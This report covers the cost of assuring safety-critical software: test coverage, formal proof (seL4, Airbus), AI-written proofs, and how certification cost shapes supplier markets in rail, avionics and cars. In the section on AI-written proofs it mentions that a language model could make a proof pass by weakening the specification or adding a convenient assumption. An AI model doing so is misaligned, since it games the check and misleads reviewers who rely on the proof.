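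Tools can now automatically generate tests that achieve MC/DC on a model, but Heimdahl's group at the University of Minnesota found that for most of the systems it studied, such tests were significantly worse at finding faults than the same number of random tests. They were much better on one system with a different structure. One likely reason for the poor results is that a test can exercise a condition without the effect reaching any output that the test checks. The group still considers MC/DC a good measure of tests that people write from the requirements, so an assessor needs to know how a company produced its tests as well as what coverage they reached.

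A company that keeps its design in a model also depends on the tool's supplier for as long as it maintains the software. SCADE has belonged to three companies since the 1990s. If a generator is no longer available, its users may lose the development environment they need to change software under its original approval. Naks and colleagues proposed open-source generators partly to avoid this dependence, since avionics software may need support for 80 years.

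### Requirements, tests and links from language models

Language models could automate work that code generators leave to people. *TraceLLM* (2026) investigates how much improving the prompts helps language models find trace links between requirements, designs, code and tests. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) uses them to produce compliance tests from regulations, and *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) covers using them to translate requirements into formal notation.

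The existing rules on tools apply to code generated by language models. If a tool replaces a manual step and nobody checks the result, the developer has to qualify the tool. Qualifying a language model would be difficult because it may give different answers to the same request and has no exact specification to test it against. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that traceability under DO-178C depends on formal syntax and deterministic compilation. The practical alternative is to treat the output as a draft and have an engineer review it, which saves time on writing the code but not on checking it.

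For trace links, the saving depends mainly on how many links the model misses. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a program has 1,000 requirements and 5,000 pieces of code, and a language model proposes 3,000 links. An engineer can check those in 50 hours at a minute each. But looking for missed links among the 5 million possible pairs would take nearly 1,400 hours, even at a second each. Engineers can easily spot a requirement with no links, but it is hard to notice that one has two links instead of three, and the missing link might lead the team to skip a test it needed to repeat after a later change.

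If the same language model writes a detailed requirement and the test for it, both may contain the same misinterpretation of the original intention, and the faulty program will pass. Using a second model only partly solves this, because the two models may make the same mistakes, as the student programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

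## Replacing tests with proof

Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by a machine, that software meets a precise specification. A proof can cover every possible input, while each test covers only one, so aviation regulators let developers use proofs in place of some tests. For decades, writing proofs took so much labour that developers used the method only for small, critical programs. Language models can now do much of that work, but people still have to decide what the software should do.

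### What two tests can miss

The developers of seL4, the kernel that Boeing used in its helicopter, illustrate the difference in *seL4* with a fragment of C in which x, y and z are whole numbers:

```
if (x < y) z = x / y;
else       z = y / x;
```

Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and one with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line and take both branches. The decision has only one condition, so they even achieve MC/DC. But the program still divides by zero if x is −1 and y is 0, or if x is 0 and y is −1.

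A proof tool turns each division into a statement that must hold for all values. For the first division, the statement is that y is never zero when x is less than y. The tool cannot prove this because it is false. Suppose the engineer knows that both numbers are speeds above zero and adds this as a precondition, an assumption about the inputs. If x is above zero and y is larger than x, then y is also above zero, so the first division is safe. The second division is safe because it divides by x, which the precondition requires to be above zero. This argument covers every pair of positive numbers. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers at a million pairs a second would take more than 500,000 years.

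The precondition also rules out a fault that the developers do not mention, in which dividing the most negative 32-bit number by −1 gives a result one too large to store.

The engineer must now prove that the inputs are positive wherever the program uses this fragment. The proof shows only that the divisions are safe. To show that z is correct, the engineer has to write a postcondition that defines the right answer, and if that definition is wrong, the tool will accept a program that does the wrong thing.

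### What DO-333 requires instead of coverage

DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, sets out how proof can replace some tests. Structural coverage has no meaning for a proof, because nobody runs the program. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, list four activities that take its place. The developer must:

- show that a proof covers each requirement, and justify every assumption behind it;
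- show that the requirements are complete, so that they define an output for every input condition;
- show that no output depends on an input it should not depend on;
- search for code that matches no requirement, which engineers have to do by review.

Most proofs concern source code, so the developer also has to show that the compiler preserved the proven properties. In SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof, developers can compile the preconditions and postconditions into the program so that integration tests check them. Military Embedded Systems describes repeating those tests with the conditions left out of the compiled program and comparing the outputs.

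The developer must qualify the proof tool, but this is easier than qualifying a code generator because a proof tool cannot insert an error into the program. Proof mainly replaces unit tests, because the developer must still test the program on the real computer. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues write in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that these tests also find faults in the hardware, which Airbus often develops almost from scratch for a new aircraft.

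### Airbus, Dassault and Rockwell Collins

Airbus began replacing unit tests with "unit proof" in 2002, before DO-333 existed, and had to negotiate the change with the authorities. During detailed design, an engineer writes the requirements for each C function as logical conditions. Once the function is written, a tool called Caveat tries to prove that it meets those conditions, and an engineer guides the proof by hand where the tool fails. Airbus has used the method on parts of the software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

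Souyris and colleagues describe the process without giving its cost. Moy and colleagues say it takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can easily repeat the proofs after a change, but they give no figure either. Both groups include Airbus engineers, and neither compares the process with conventional testing of a similar Airbus program. The best evidence of a saving is that Airbus kept using the method on later aircraft.

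Dassault, which makes Falcon business jets, used proof tools to check that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred assumptions in its flight-control software. Control engineers had done this by hand, which took an estimated person-month for each release. Setting up the tools also took about a person-month, so Dassault reported no saving on the first release and a saving of roughly a person-month on each later one. The saving was small, and it came from replacing manual analysis rather than tests.

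The best-controlled comparison of testing and proof comes from a study sponsored by the US Air Force's research laboratory. One team tested the flight-control logic of an unmanned Lockheed Martin aircraft, and another used model checking, a method that examines every state a design can reach. One part of the logic, which compared three redundant signals, had 60 trillion reachable states. Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012) reports that the model-checking team found 12 errors and the testing team found none, although testing took 60% of the combined effort.

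This is strong evidence that model checking finds errors that testers miss in this kind of logic, but weaker evidence about the cost of a whole project. Rockwell Collins had helped develop the software that prepared the models for checking, the study covered only three parts of one aircraft's design, and engineers would still have had to verify the final code.

### The proof of seL4

The fullest public record of what proof costs comes from the seL4 kernel. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The main proof, finished in July 2009, covers 7,500 lines of C in the single-processor version. It leaves out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and it assumes that the hardware works. It also assumed a correct compiler until later work extended the proof to the compiled program.

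The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each operation does, a working prototype written in Haskell shows how, and the C program does it fast enough for real use. The team then proved that the prototype does only what the specification allows and that the C program does only what the prototype allows. Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, verified all 200,000 lines of the proof, more than 20 for each line of C.

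Most of the effort in the first step went into proving about 80 invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, if the kernel keeps a list of waiting programs with links in both directions, every backward link must point to the right entry. Proving an invariant takes a lot of work because the team has to show that every operation preserves it, including operations unrelated to it.

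Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the prototype meets the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C matches the prototype | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The team made these rough estimates afterwards. The often-quoted total of about 25 person-years includes exploratory work the team later dropped. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, from the same group, estimates that a repeat would take under 10 person-years, and the 2014 paper estimates 8, because the tools and libraries now exist.

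The proof uncovered 144 bugs in the C code, compared with 16 found earlier through testing and use. The comparison favors proof, because the kernel had been used in only a few student projects and adapted to another processor, and had not undergone anything like a Level A test campaign. The first step of the proof also led to about 500 changes to the specification and the prototype, about half of them because of design errors.

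### Why the price per line varies

Published costs for seL4 range from $127 to about $700 a line of code. Klein's 2010 paper, *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, puts the whole 25 person-years at about $700 a line, the 12 person-years spent verifying the kernel itself at under $350, and a repeat at about $230. The 2014 paper gives $362 a line for 22.7 person-years and $127 for a repeat.

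The effort is nearly the same in both papers, so the difference in cost must come mostly from the price of labour. Each person-year costs $28 per line of code in the 2010 paper and $16 in the 2014 paper. For 8,700 lines, that implies about $244,000 per person-year in the 2010 paper and $139,000 in the 2014 paper. The table shows the cost of the same work at both rates.

| Work counted | Person-years | Cost per line, 2010 price | Cost per line, 2014 price |
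|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including dropped work | 25 | $700 | $399 |
| Kernel, proof and tools | 22.7 | $636 | $362 |
| Kernel and proof, without the tools | 13.7 | $384 | $218 |
| A repeat | 8 | $224 | $127 |

A third figure, "less than $400", comes from microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), on the blog of Gernot Heiser, who led the research group. Heiser cites the 2014 paper and says the figure leaves out the tools, but the $362 in that paper includes them. At the 2010 labour price, the kernel and proof without the tools come to $384, which fits his description.

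Some people have claimed that proof makes software 25 times as expensive. Toby (2015), a member of the seL4 team, suggests that this figure came from comparing seL4's 25 person-years with about one person-year for a kernel with little or no testing.

### Compared with other kernels

The seL4 team often compares its costs with a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for software at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. Neither EAL6 nor the level above it requires a proof about the code itself, so seL4 appears to offer stronger evidence for less money. The $1,000 figure comes from an estimate made in about 2006 by Green Hills, a maker of competing kernels.

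Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Common Criteria mostly concern security and verification is only part of certification. The Green Hills estimate, unlike the seL4 figures, includes evaluation and certification. The team later added security proofs for $78 a line, bringing the total to $440 a line at the 2014 labour price and about $770 at the 2010 price. The saving is therefore roughly a quarter to a half, minus the cost of an evaluation.

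The other comparison is with Pistachio, a similar kernel that a German team built in about 6 person-years without verifying it. Heiser says that seL4 cost only two to three times as much. That is right if the tools are left out (13.7 person-years against 6), but with the tools the ratio is 3.8. The seL4 team wrote its own kernel in 2.2 person-years, and the proof multiplied that effort by 6 without the tools and by 10 with them.

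In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) expect that repeating the seL4 work would cost around $200 a line, which they call comparable to similar low-assurance software. Some of them worked for General Dynamics, which was building products on seL4. The comparison may hold for kernels, which are unusually hard to write, but ordinary embedded software costs about $15 to $40 a line.

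Level A is a better comparison for aircraft software. Repeating the seL4 work in 8 person-years would produce about 5 lines per person per day, the same rate as the Brazilian flight-control team. An experienced team might therefore have been able to prove a small program correct for about the cost of testing it to Level A, even without AI. However, the 8 person-years are a forecast and exclude the records DO-178C requires. The seL4 project also states on its certification page that it knows of nobody who has yet qualified Isabelle for use under the standard.

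### Changing a proved program

A change to the kernel can invalidate part of the proof, and the cost of repairing it varies enormously.

| Change to seL4 | Effort to build | Effort to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New operation combining existing ones | 1 day | under a week |
| Interrupts, memory tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5–2 years |
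| One-time permissions to reply to a message | not given | about 1 year |

The last change affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel.

Proof makes it easier to find what a change has broken. After every edit, a computer rechecks all the proofs and identifies the parts that no longer hold. The seL4 team also no longer has to make one common kind of change, correcting code that departs from its specification, because the verified code has no known departures.

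Heiser's group later reduced the effort with Cogent, a language whose compiler produces both C code and a proof that the C is correct. For two functions of a file system, the remaining manual proof took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The difference is not entirely due to Cogent, because file systems are easier to divide into independent parts than kernels. The resulting programs also used about twice as much processor time.

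### Proofs written by AI

Since late 2025, language models have been able to write many such proofs for a few dollars each. Much of the evidence concerns Verus, a tool for proving properties of programs written in Rust. The programmer states what a function must do, and Verus tries to prove automatically that the code does it. Harder proofs need hints, such as invariants and intermediate steps, which experts used to have to write.

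*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) drew 849 proof tasks from Rust systems that people had already verified. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of them, while an older tool, AutoVerus, completed 20%. Opus took an average of 15 minutes and $13.65 per task, which would buy about eight minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Its average cost per task ranged from $1.86 to $32.87 across projects, and its success rate was lowest (83%) on the most expensive one. Smaller models may reduce the price further. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a small model, trained specially for Verus, that did much better than OpenAI's o4-mini at 4% of the cost.

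People had already done some of the hardest work in these tasks by writing the specifications and dividing each system into provable pieces. When *SeVerus* (2026) gradually removed the surrounding proof material, all three models it tested succeeded less often and cost more. A team verifying a new system starts with none of this material, so $13.65 a proof is too low for its budget.

The cost of writing proofs in Isabelle has also fallen. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a proof of 2,071 lines for $140, or about 7 cents a line. A person had to correct one misunderstanding about how the software responded. The seL4 proof cost roughly $14 a line at the 2014 labour price, or $2.8 million for 200,000 lines. At 7 cents a line, a proof of that length would cost about $14,000.

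That estimate is probably far too optimistic, because the parts of a large proof depend on each other. Heiser says human effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. If the cost of an AI-written proof grew with the square of its length, 200,000 lines would cost about $1.3 million, nearly half of what the seL4 proof cost. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred, and only attempting a proof of that size could show which is closer.

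Results on seL4 itself are less encouraging. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a theorem from the kernel's invariant proofs that existing models could not prove, even after several rounds of feedback from error messages. Stronger models have come out since the study appeared in March. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), which also uses seL4, the researchers give the model each statement to prove and the relevant context, so people have again done the planning.

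AI-written proofs need less human review than AI-written tests and trace links, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. A company would therefore need to qualify the checker but not the language model. Reviewers can skip the thousands of lines of proof and read only the specification and the assumptions. They have to read these because a model could make a proof succeed by weakening the specification or adding a convenient assumption.

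### The specification still needs people

In 2026, AI systems also wrote machine-checked proofs of long-open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had agreed on how to state these problems long before, often in a sentence or two, but nobody has agreed in advance on exactly what a new brake controller should do in every circumstance.

A precise specification also reduces the AI's work. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested models on fixing reported problems in real software. Supplying a specification cut the text that Claude Opus 4.8 had to process per solved problem by about a quarter. Requiring a machine-checked proof added little to the cost.

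Writing the specification of seL4 was cheap. If the proofs and tools had been free, the team would have spent only 2.7 person-years on the kernel and its specifications, or $43 to $76 a line, not far above the price of ordinary embedded software. But the team found many errors in its first specification and the prototype only by trying to prove that the two agreed. At each mismatch, someone who understood the kernel had to decide which was wrong. AI can find mismatches quickly, but these decisions still take an expert's time.

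On an aircraft, decisions about what the software should do matter more than the code. Proving that MCAS met its specification would not have prevented either 737 MAX crash. However easy proofs became, developers would still need hazard analysis, requirements reviews and tests on real hardware. If unit testing takes about 30% of development effort, as the makers of SCADE claimed, then replacing it with proofs could save only about that much, even if the proofs took no effort.

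## How certification cost limits who can supply

Because certification is mostly a one-off cost, it favours companies that expect to sell many units or already hold an approval. Competition authorities have studied its effect most closely in railway signalling. They found that certification keeps suppliers out, but so do uncertain orders, incompatible equipment and buyers who prefer what they know.

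### Spreading a fixed cost

Suppose a component costs $10 million to certify. That is $20,000 per unit over 500 aircraft, or $2 per unit over 5 million cars. If a newcomer takes a fifth of each market from an established supplier that paid the same amount, certification costs the newcomer $100,000 per aircraft, compared with $25,000 for its rival, and $10 per car, compared with $2.50. A slightly better product could make up for the extra $7.50 per car, but the difference per aircraft is $75,000.

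The established supplier has also already spent its $10 million, so it can respond to a rival by cutting its price almost to the cost of making the next unit. The rival won't invest unless it expects to get its money back. Experience adds to the established supplier's advantage, since companies with many approvals tend to report lower quality assurance costs.

A rough limit on the number of suppliers a market can support, if they share it equally, is:

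number of suppliers = units sold × profit per unit before fixed costs / fixed cost per supplier

If each aircraft unit earns $50,000 (an invented figure), a market of 500 units yields $25 million, enough for two suppliers to recover certification costs of $10 million each. But suppliers usually have other fixed costs. If ordinary design and tooling cost each supplier another $15 million, the market can support only one. Abolishing certification would not change this, because two suppliers would still need to recover $30 million. Expensive certification is therefore not always the reason a market has so few suppliers.

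### Two suppliers on Britain's railways

The market for signalling on Britain's main lines is more like the market for aircraft than for cars, with a few large orders from one main customer, Network Rail, which runs the tracks. The most critical part is the interlocking, which lets a train pass a signal only when the route ahead is locked and no other train can cross it. British Rail developed a computerised version, Solid State Interlocking, in the mid-1980s. After privatisation the rights passed to two companies, and later takeovers brought them to their current owners, Siemens and Alstom.

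The *Signalling market study* (2021) by the Office of Rail and Road, the British rail regulator, found that Siemens, Alstom and their predecessors had made about 97% of the electronic interlockings installed since 1990. Their share of Network Rail's spending on major signalling projects rose from about 70% in the early 2000s to a projected 90% for 2019 to 2024. The two firms reached this position by inheriting a working product that the state railway had developed, not by outlasting rivals in the approval process.

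Network Rail seems to pay more because of the lack of competition. It usually signed framework contracts lasting several years with a few suppliers and awarded most projects to them directly. Consultants working for ORR compared 75 projects awarded directly with 22 put out to tender. Final prices averaged 31% above budget for the directly awarded projects and 4% below budget for the tendered ones. When the consultants left out one type of project, the gap narrowed, with averages of 33% and 9% above budget. The two groups of projects may also have differed in difficulty.

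Siemens and Alstom later tried to merge, which ORR described as effectively a "2 to 1" merger in British signalling. The European Commission prohibited the merger in 2019 (*Case M.8677*). According to Railway-News, the Commission found that the merged company would have dominated the supply of ETCS train-control equipment across the European Economic Area, and of stand-alone interlockings in several countries. Its signalling share would have been about three times that of its closest competitor, according to National Law Review.

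Siemens and Alstom argued that Chinese suppliers would soon compete with them. The Commission disagreed, partly because of Europe's high safety and technical standards. Railway Age's *EC blocks Siemens-Alstom merger* reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said no Chinese supplier had taken part in a European signalling contract and that CRRC, China's giant train maker, did more than 90% of its business at home. Size alone had evidently not brought Chinese firms into the European market, although they may have had little reason to try.

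### What approval costs a newcomer

The best British figures come from ORR's study and from the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) inquiry into Hitachi's plan to buy Thales's rail signalling business. The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Hitachi Rail, Ltd of Thales SA's Ground Transportation Systems* (2023) contains estimates from suppliers and Network Rail.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Time |
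|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers, to ORR | adapting an interlocking for Britain | £15–20 million | 3–5 years, in some cases up to 10 |
| Suppliers, to the CMA | approval of a digital interlocking, trackside ETCS and a control system | £14.6 million on average | 4 years on average |
| Network Rail, to the CMA | approval of ETCS technology | £10 million | 2–3 years |

Suppliers had a reason to estimate high because they wanted Network Rail to share these costs. Network Rail had a reason to estimate low because it wanted more bidders, but the figures are still fairly close. Suppliers gave ORR a higher figure for one interlocking than they gave the CMA for a whole system, probably because older British signalling needs more complicated logic than digital signalling.

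Some of this cost comes from redesign rather than certification. Network Rail told ORR that two interlockings from other European countries "easily met the safety requirements" but needed considerable redesign to follow British signalling principles. Much of the money therefore went into changing how a safe product worked. The redesign also required more assurance work, because evidence gathered abroad did not cover the altered software.

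ORR calculated that a company earning a 10% profit margin would need £200 million of work to recover £20 million, and it considered 10% unusually high for a newcomer. The Thales business earned 5% in 2020 and 3% in 2019, according to the CMA. At those margins the company would need £400 million or nearly £670 million of work. (This overstates the problem a little, because Thales's margins already allow for some development spending.)

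The contracts on offer were often too small for that. ORR lists the expected value of each regional lot in the major signalling framework that Network Rail awarded in 2020:

| Region | Expected value | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | £542 million | Alstom |
| Scotland | £348 million | Siemens |
| Southern | £312 million | Alstom |
| North West and Central | £63 million | Siemens |
| Wales and Western | £0 | Hitachi and Linbrooke |

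Only the Eastern lot would have earned back £20 million at a 5% margin. Hitachi, the only winner apart from Siemens and Alstom, received a place on the framework but was not expected to get any work from it.

Even the expected values were not guaranteed. Network Rail could not borrow or move money between its five-year budgets, so when projects overran it cancelled or postponed others. Between 2006 and 2021, it failed to release 55% of the signalling work it had planned. If the Eastern lot had followed that pattern, it would have brought in about £244 million, too little to recover £20 million at a 5% margin. Suppliers told ORR that they were willing to pay to develop British products if they had a reasonable chance of recovering the money. This suggests that uncertainty about the work deterred them at least as much as the development cost.

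### Approved products that did not spread

The experience of the Italian firm Ansaldo in Britain suggests that approval is not the main barrier to a supplier's growth. Ansaldo supplied both the interlocking and ETCS for Network Rail's first ETCS project, on the Cambrian Line in Wales, which it completed in 2011. Hitachi later bought the company, yet by 2020 Hitachi and the engineering firm Atkins together accounted for only about 2% of Britain's electronic interlockings. Even after the Cambrian project, Hitachi still had more to do in 2023 before its interlocking for new digital projects had British approval.

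ORR found several reasons why new products do not spread. A supplier needs a sponsor inside Network Rail, usually a regional manager, who will try the product on a real project. That manager is responsible for keeping trains running and gains little by going first. Maintenance engineers must stay qualified on every type of equipment they look after, which limits how many types they can take on. Some regional policies and tender documents named the established suppliers' products, which ruled out competition.

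New equipment also has to exchange data with the equipment already on neighbouring track. ORR found that this had raised costs on some projects and led suppliers to withdraw from one major tender. But it found no clear evidence that worries about compatibility often deter bidders, and Network Rail said it knew of no supplier put off by them. Incompatibility seems to do more harm indirectly, by giving regional managers a reason to ask for the brand they already have.

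Some of this caution has little to do with regulators. London Underground hired Bombardier in a 2009 procurement to resignal four lines, then cancelled the contract after finding that the system needed much more development. After a review, KPMG recommended giving more weight to technical ability than to price, and the next tender gave technical ability 70% of the marks. Any buyer of complex equipment might react this way to a failed project, but the change favours suppliers with a long record.

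Control systems, the workstations from which signallers set routes, are less critical than interlockings because the interlocking still blocks an unsafe route. In the 1990s the predecessors of one specialist, Resonate, supplied every new control system. By 2020 Siemens and Alstom had 54% of the installed systems. A dominant supplier can evidently lose market share faster where safety depends less on the software. However, Siemens and Alstom were the two companies that already supplied the interlockings, and they could sell both together, so the comparison does not show that lighter assurance lets small firms in. Resonate has survived as a specialist. In October 2026 AtkinsRéalis, formerly Atkins, chose Resonate's control system for lines around Ashford and north Kent (Nugent, 2026, *Resonate selected by AtkinsRéalis to support Ashford signalling re-control programme*).

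A company can also enter the market by installing another supplier's approved product. For years Atkins won a sizeable share of major projects with interlockings licensed from the predecessors of Siemens and Alstom. This has become harder. In the 2012 competition for major work, companies without their own interlocking made 25 of the 56 bids and won two places. In the next competition, they made one of the 21 bids and lost. Network Rail required the winners to supply interlockings to competitors, but by early 2021 nobody had tested the obligation. Atkins told the CMA that it had struggled to get timely or competitive offers from Siemens and Alstom. However, on a framework for smaller jobs, where no bidder could win more than one contract, companies without their own interlocking won four places and manufacturers won two.

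Neither authority quantified how much approval matters relative to other factors. The CMA compared suppliers on their technology (of which approval was only one part), management experience, British experience, ability to innovate, price and financial strength. It thought that differences in approval cost between Hitachi and Thales would give either firm only a small advantage. That finding is less relevant to a small company, for which £10 million is a much larger risk.

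ETCS, a common technical standard meant to replace separate national systems, has not removed the concentration. The CMA found that Siemens, Alstom, Thales and Hitachi together held 90% to 100% of the European market for digital main-line signalling. They were also the only companies that had delivered European projects worth more than £100 million. The CMA would allow Hitachi to buy Thales's business only if Hitachi sold its own main-line signalling operations in Britain, France and Germany. The European Commission also made its approval conditional, because the merger would have created high market shares in France and Germany (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves Hitachi Rail’s acquisition of Thales’ ground transportation business*).

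### Two newcomers after the terms changed

Network Rail then changed its terms without lowering its safety requirements. For a ten-year framework starting in 2024, it guaranteed some initial work and offered to pay part of the cost of developing products for Britain. Bidders did not need British experience, and their technology did not need British approval until after they had won, so a losing bidder would not have spent £10 million or more on approval.

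Two of the four places for digital signalling went to partnerships with newcomers, and the other two went to Siemens and Alstom, according to Network Rail. The Spanish company CAF, which the CMA had described as inactive in British signalling, won with AtkinsRéalis. Thales, which had sold only some lesser equipment on British main lines, won with the contractor VolkerRail. In each partnership, the manufacturer brought the technology, and its British partner brought the staff and local knowledge the manufacturer lacked.

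The digital part of the framework is worth about £3 billion. If the four suppliers shared it equally, each would receive £750 million and make £37.5 million in profit at a 5% margin. Approval, at £14.6 million, would equal less than 2% of a supplier's sales but nearly 40% of its profit. This helps explain why guaranteed work and a contribution to development costs could change a company's decision, even though approval adds little to the price of a railway.

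The change is good evidence that the buyer can reduce the barrier without weakening assurance. Its effect is hard to isolate, though, because Network Rail was moving to digital signalling at the same time, which made the newcomers' European products more relevant. Both newcomers were also established manufacturers with ETCS projects in other countries, so their success is weak evidence of how a start-up would fare. The CMA expected entry to become harder again once the winners had ten years of British experience.

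### Operating systems for aircraft

A certified avionics operating system has a high fixed cost and few customers. At an assumed $100 an hour, the hours of scrutiny that LynuxWorks estimated for a large kernel would cost $4 million to $8 million, before any testing. Divided among five customers, that is $0.8 million to $1.6 million each; among 50, it is $80,000 to $160,000. Only a handful of companies sell such systems for the most critical uses, including Wind River, Green Hills, DDC-I, SYSGO and Lynx (formerly LynuxWorks).

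It is hard to say how much certification affects the number of suppliers. A manufacturer that switches operating systems has to adapt its programs and repeat its timing and integration tests, so suppliers keep their customers for decades. Certification makes switching more expensive, but companies also hesitate to replace operating systems in products that don't need it. The standard ARINC 653 interface reduces the cost of switching, and the FAA's acceptance letters reduce the cost of reusing software. No newcomer appears to have published what it spent to gain its first approval.

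In the largest avionics merger of recent years, American and European authorities let United Technologies buy Rockwell Collins in 2018 on condition that the companies sold certain overlapping businesses, including ice protection and the actuators that move an airliner's horizontal stabiliser. These overlaps were mainly in hardware. The companies overlapped much less in cockpit electronics, so the case did not test whether software certification keeps competitors out of that market.

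### Reusable parts and open-source software in cars

Certification that costs $10 million adds only $2 to the cost of each of 5 million cars, so it can hardly explain why a mass-market carmaker buys from a few large suppliers. Liability probably matters more. If a fault led to a recall costing $100 a car (an invented figure), the total would be $500 million, 50 times the cost of certification, and a small supplier could not pay its share. Certification cost matters more to a company that makes 5,000 sports cars, because the same $10 million comes to $2,000 a car.

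Such a company can buy a component that somebody else has already assessed. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part, called a "safety element out of context", before it knows which car will use it. An operating system supplier might assume that its customers need ASIL B and that a separate timer will restart the computer if the software stops responding. It develops the product on those assumptions and lists them in a safety manual. Each carmaker must then check that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle. If the vehicle's computer has no such timer, the carmaker has to add one or justify another safeguard. Every customer therefore still pays for integration, even though the supplier pays most of the assurance cost only once.

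Anyone may use Linux as a shared component free of charge, but it is hard to certify because its developers did not write the requirements and trace links that a safety standard expects, and they change it constantly. ELISA, a project that the Linux Foundation started in 2019, works on methods for using Linux in safety-critical products but does not certify it. In 2025 the software company Red Hat obtained ASIL B certification for its version of Linux for vehicles. The most critical steering and braking functions need the stricter ASIL D, although a carmaker could run those on a separate computer.

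A certified Linux makes it easier for a small company to supply vehicle applications, because it can buy an operating system instead of building and assessing one. It does little for a company that wants to sell a rival operating system, because Red Hat's certificate covers only Red Hat's product. A competitor could start from the same free code but would have to produce its own safety evidence and update it with each security fix.

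Sharing the safety evidence as well as the code would help more than sharing the code alone. In June 2025, eleven carmakers and suppliers, most of them German, agreed to develop common open-source software for vehicles. If eleven companies split a $10 million assurance bill equally, each would pay about $0.9 million. A newcomer could gain even more if the group also published its requirements, tests and safety analyses, because it would start with evidence it had not paid for. It would still have to show that the evidence applied to its own version and hardware, and somebody would have to pay to maintain the shared records for as long as the cars were on the road.

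## Whether certification cost keeps safer equipment out of use

A rule that keeps a supplier out of a market also keeps out the supplier's products, and some of those products might have saved lives. If approval makes a protective device too expensive, people keep the older and more dangerous arrangement. A stricter rule for the device can then increase the total number of deaths. (Corrections to equipment already in service can wait for the same reason.)

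Hayhurst and colleagues warned in 1999 that excessive cost and delay could harm safety by slowing the adoption of new safety technology. They gave this as a reason for surveying the industry and did not try to measure the effect. Small aircraft have since provided the longest test of the argument, and the best evidence for it comes from home-built insulin systems.

### When lighter approval saves lives

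Suppose a cockpit device prevents b deaths a year for every 10,000 aircraft that carry it. For the same number of aircraft, its own failures cause f deaths a year under strict approval and F under light approval. If u and U are the numbers of aircraft that carry it under strict and light approval, in tens of thousands, light approval reduces total deaths when:

(U − u) × b > U × F − u × f

The left side is the number of lives saved by wider adoption, and the right side is the number lost to extra device failures.

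In a hypothetical example, 10,000 aircraft carry a safety device under strict approval and 30,000 carry it under light approval. For every 10,000 aircraft, the device prevents 3 deaths a year, and its failures cause 0.1 deaths a year under strict approval and 0.5 under light approval. Light approval then prevents 6 more deaths a year through wider adoption and causes 1.4 more through failures. If the lower price attracts no new buyers, light approval prevents no additional deaths and causes 0.4 more a year.

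With the same failure rates, the growth in uptake needed to justify light approval depends on how useful the device is:

| Deaths prevented a year per 10,000 equipped aircraft | Uptake must grow by more than |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 400% |
| 0.5 or less | no growth is enough |

Less rigorous certification can be worthwhile for a very useful device even if the device then fails five times as often, but it probably isn't for a device that offers little benefit. The decision depends on how much good the device does and how many more people would buy it as a result.

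### Angle-of-attack indicators

An angle-of-attack indicator shows the pilot how close the wing is to a stall. Most pilots of small aircraft judge this from their airspeed, which the magazine *Flying* calls an inaccurate substitute. *Angle of Attack Equipment in General Aviation Operations* (Dillman, Pruchnicki and colleagues, 2018), a study for the FAA, reports that a committee of officials and industry representatives reviewed 2,472 fatal accidents from 2001 to 2010 in general aviation, which covers most civil flying outside the airlines. The committee attributed 1,259 of them, about half, to loss of control in flight.

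The approval process seemed to be keeping angle of attack indicators out of cockpits. A manufacturers' representative quoted in Avionics Today's *FAA Alters Angle of Attack for Crash Prevention* (2014) said that fitting one cost about $500 without certification paperwork and $5,000 or more with it. Manufacturers wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to emphasise the gap. But the FAA agreed, in its announcement in AEA's *FAA Publishes Policy Accepting ASTM Standard for Supplemental Angle of Attack Indicators*, that the effort and cost of approval had limited the indicators' use.

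In February 2014 the FAA relaxed its rules for angle-of-attack indicators. Manufacturers could now certify to the agency that an indicator met an ASTM industry standard, and owners could install it as a minor modification, according to *FAA Releases Relaxed AoA Policy for GA Aircraft* (2014) from the Experimental Aircraft Association, which had supported the change. Manufacturers introduced four new indicators that July. Garmin, a large maker of small-aircraft electronics, priced its own at about $1,500 before installation, well below $5,000 but still three times the uncertified price.

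Uptake of angle of attack indicators appears to have been disappointing. The committee behind the change still had to gather installation numbers in 2017, according to GAJSC's *Angle of Attack Indicator Update* (2017), and Dillman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the indicators were not widely used. *Flying* magazine has since reported a decline in retrofits, which it attributed to less publicity and a lack of interest among flying instructors. Price was evidently only one of the barriers. The exact number of installations is hard to find, partly because an owner can record a minor modification in the aircraft's logbook without telling the FAA.

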